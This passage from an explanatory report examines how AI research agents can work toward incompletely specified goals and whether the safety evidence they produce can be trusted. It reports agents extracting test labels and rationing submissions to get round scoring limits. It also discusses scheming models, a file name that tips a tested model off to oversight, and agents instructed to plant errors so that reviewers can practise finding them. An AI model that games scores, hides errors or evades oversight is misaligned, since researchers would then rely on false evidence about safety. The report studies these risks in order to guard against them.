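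Working out what is wanted is even harder when several people instruct the agent. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply when one robot serves people with different goals. Some of those people may have a reason to mislead the robot. For example, a laboratory head who prefers interpretability research might exaggerate that preference because they expect the agent to split its time between everyone's requests.

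### What contracts leave to other people

People often cooperate under incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals people give to AI with contracts, which are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. An employment contract doesn't forbid a research assistant from inventing data, but if the assistant does, the employer can rely on the law, professional rules and a shared sense of what the job involves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can use these sources to fill gaps in its goals, as people do.

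An agent can learn from published research rules and past disputes that secretly using test labels is cheating, even if nobody mentions it. Such norms should help it infer omitted requirements and many tacit ones. But no court or profession has decided what evidence would show that a superintelligent system is safe, so an agent can't learn that from existing norms.

Contracts can also deal with such gaps by naming who decides when the text doesn't cover a case. The Clay Mathematics Institute did this when it gave itself sole authority to interpret its prize rules, so everyone knew who would settle disputes it couldn't foresee.

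### Working without a finished goal

Several precautions, such as deciding who may change the goal, don't require anyone to state it in full. The examples below are original to this report and untested.

| Precaution | What it could mean for agents working on PGR | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible steps | Change only copies of models, inside a sandbox | Once people can no longer withdraw a system |
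| Staged commitments | Test a method on new data before trying it on a company's own models | When success at one stage is poor evidence about the next |
| Excluded outcomes | Never extract test labels or alter the scoring program | When the harm is one that nobody listed |
| A named person who may revise the goal | One researcher can replace PGR if a high score stops meaning progress | When that person can't judge the results |

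*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives a formal argument for reversible steps. It considers an agent that will learn its true goal only after a delay. Until then, the agent should balance the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of possible goals later. Suppose an agent can either permanently alter a laboratory's only copy of a model or work more slowly on a duplicate. Altering the original is worth 10 if the researchers turn out to want that change and 0 if they don't, while working on the duplicate is worth 7 in either case. The agent should choose the duplicate unless it is more than 70% sure that the researchers want the change. Keeping options open helps only if the agent eventually learns its goal, so somebody still has to settle what that goal is.

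To rule out unacceptable outcomes, another commenter on Byrnes's essay recommends methods developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Engineers specify the outcomes they can't accept, then the conditions in which those outcomes could happen. If lightning would destroy a device, for example, they design the system so that the device is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. Similarly, an agent can't extract test labels by resubmitting predictions if the server accepts only one submission. However, Wen and colleagues found that practical limits on submissions didn't stop the cheating, because agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

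### Whether these precautions are enough

The optimistic case starts from the observation that science has rarely had a definitive goal. Nineteenth-century physicists looked for the properties of the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Experiments eventually showed that they were asking the wrong question, and physics recovered. Agents could make such corrections much faster. A badly chosen metric might waste a few days and $18,000 before the person in charge could choose a better one.

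Progress on narrow problems could also help with the vague ones. Anthropic suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, people could use those methods to train agents to judge work with no clear score. Each generation of agents would then help people assess a slightly more capable successor, and nobody would have to specify the final system in advance.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, think this plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, like recognising a bus in a photograph. For others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and training agents on it teaches them to produce convincing mistakes. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for. For example,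 an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that researchers are checking whether it secretly pursues its own aims.

The hardest task is to combine many results into one estimate of whether the next system is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people initially put the chance that a system is scheming at 50%. Agents then produce ten reassuring papers. A safe system would always lead to a reassuring paper, while a scheming one would do so half the time. If the papers are independent, a scheming system would pass all ten with probability 1/1,024, and the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, even a scheming system always looks safe. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. Even if every paper were free of errors,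 a reader who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 90.

Physicists were wrong about the aether for decades and could still correct the mistake. But if people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe and release it, they may not get another attempt. Rittel and Webber similarly called each solution to a wicked problem a "one-shot" operation, in which every attempt counts.

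The precautions therefore seem adequate for research like the PGR experiment, where the models are small, the work stays in a sandbox and a mistake wastes only time and money. They are not adequate for deciding whether to release a system that people might be unable to withdraw, because whoever approves the release would be relying on evidence that agents produced and that humans may not be able to judge.

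Part of this last problem is measurable. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, helped by other agents, tries to find them. If the reviewers found only 60 of 100 planted errors, that would be a good reason to delay a release. Finding all 100 would be less informative, because an agent can plant only the kinds of error it can already identify.
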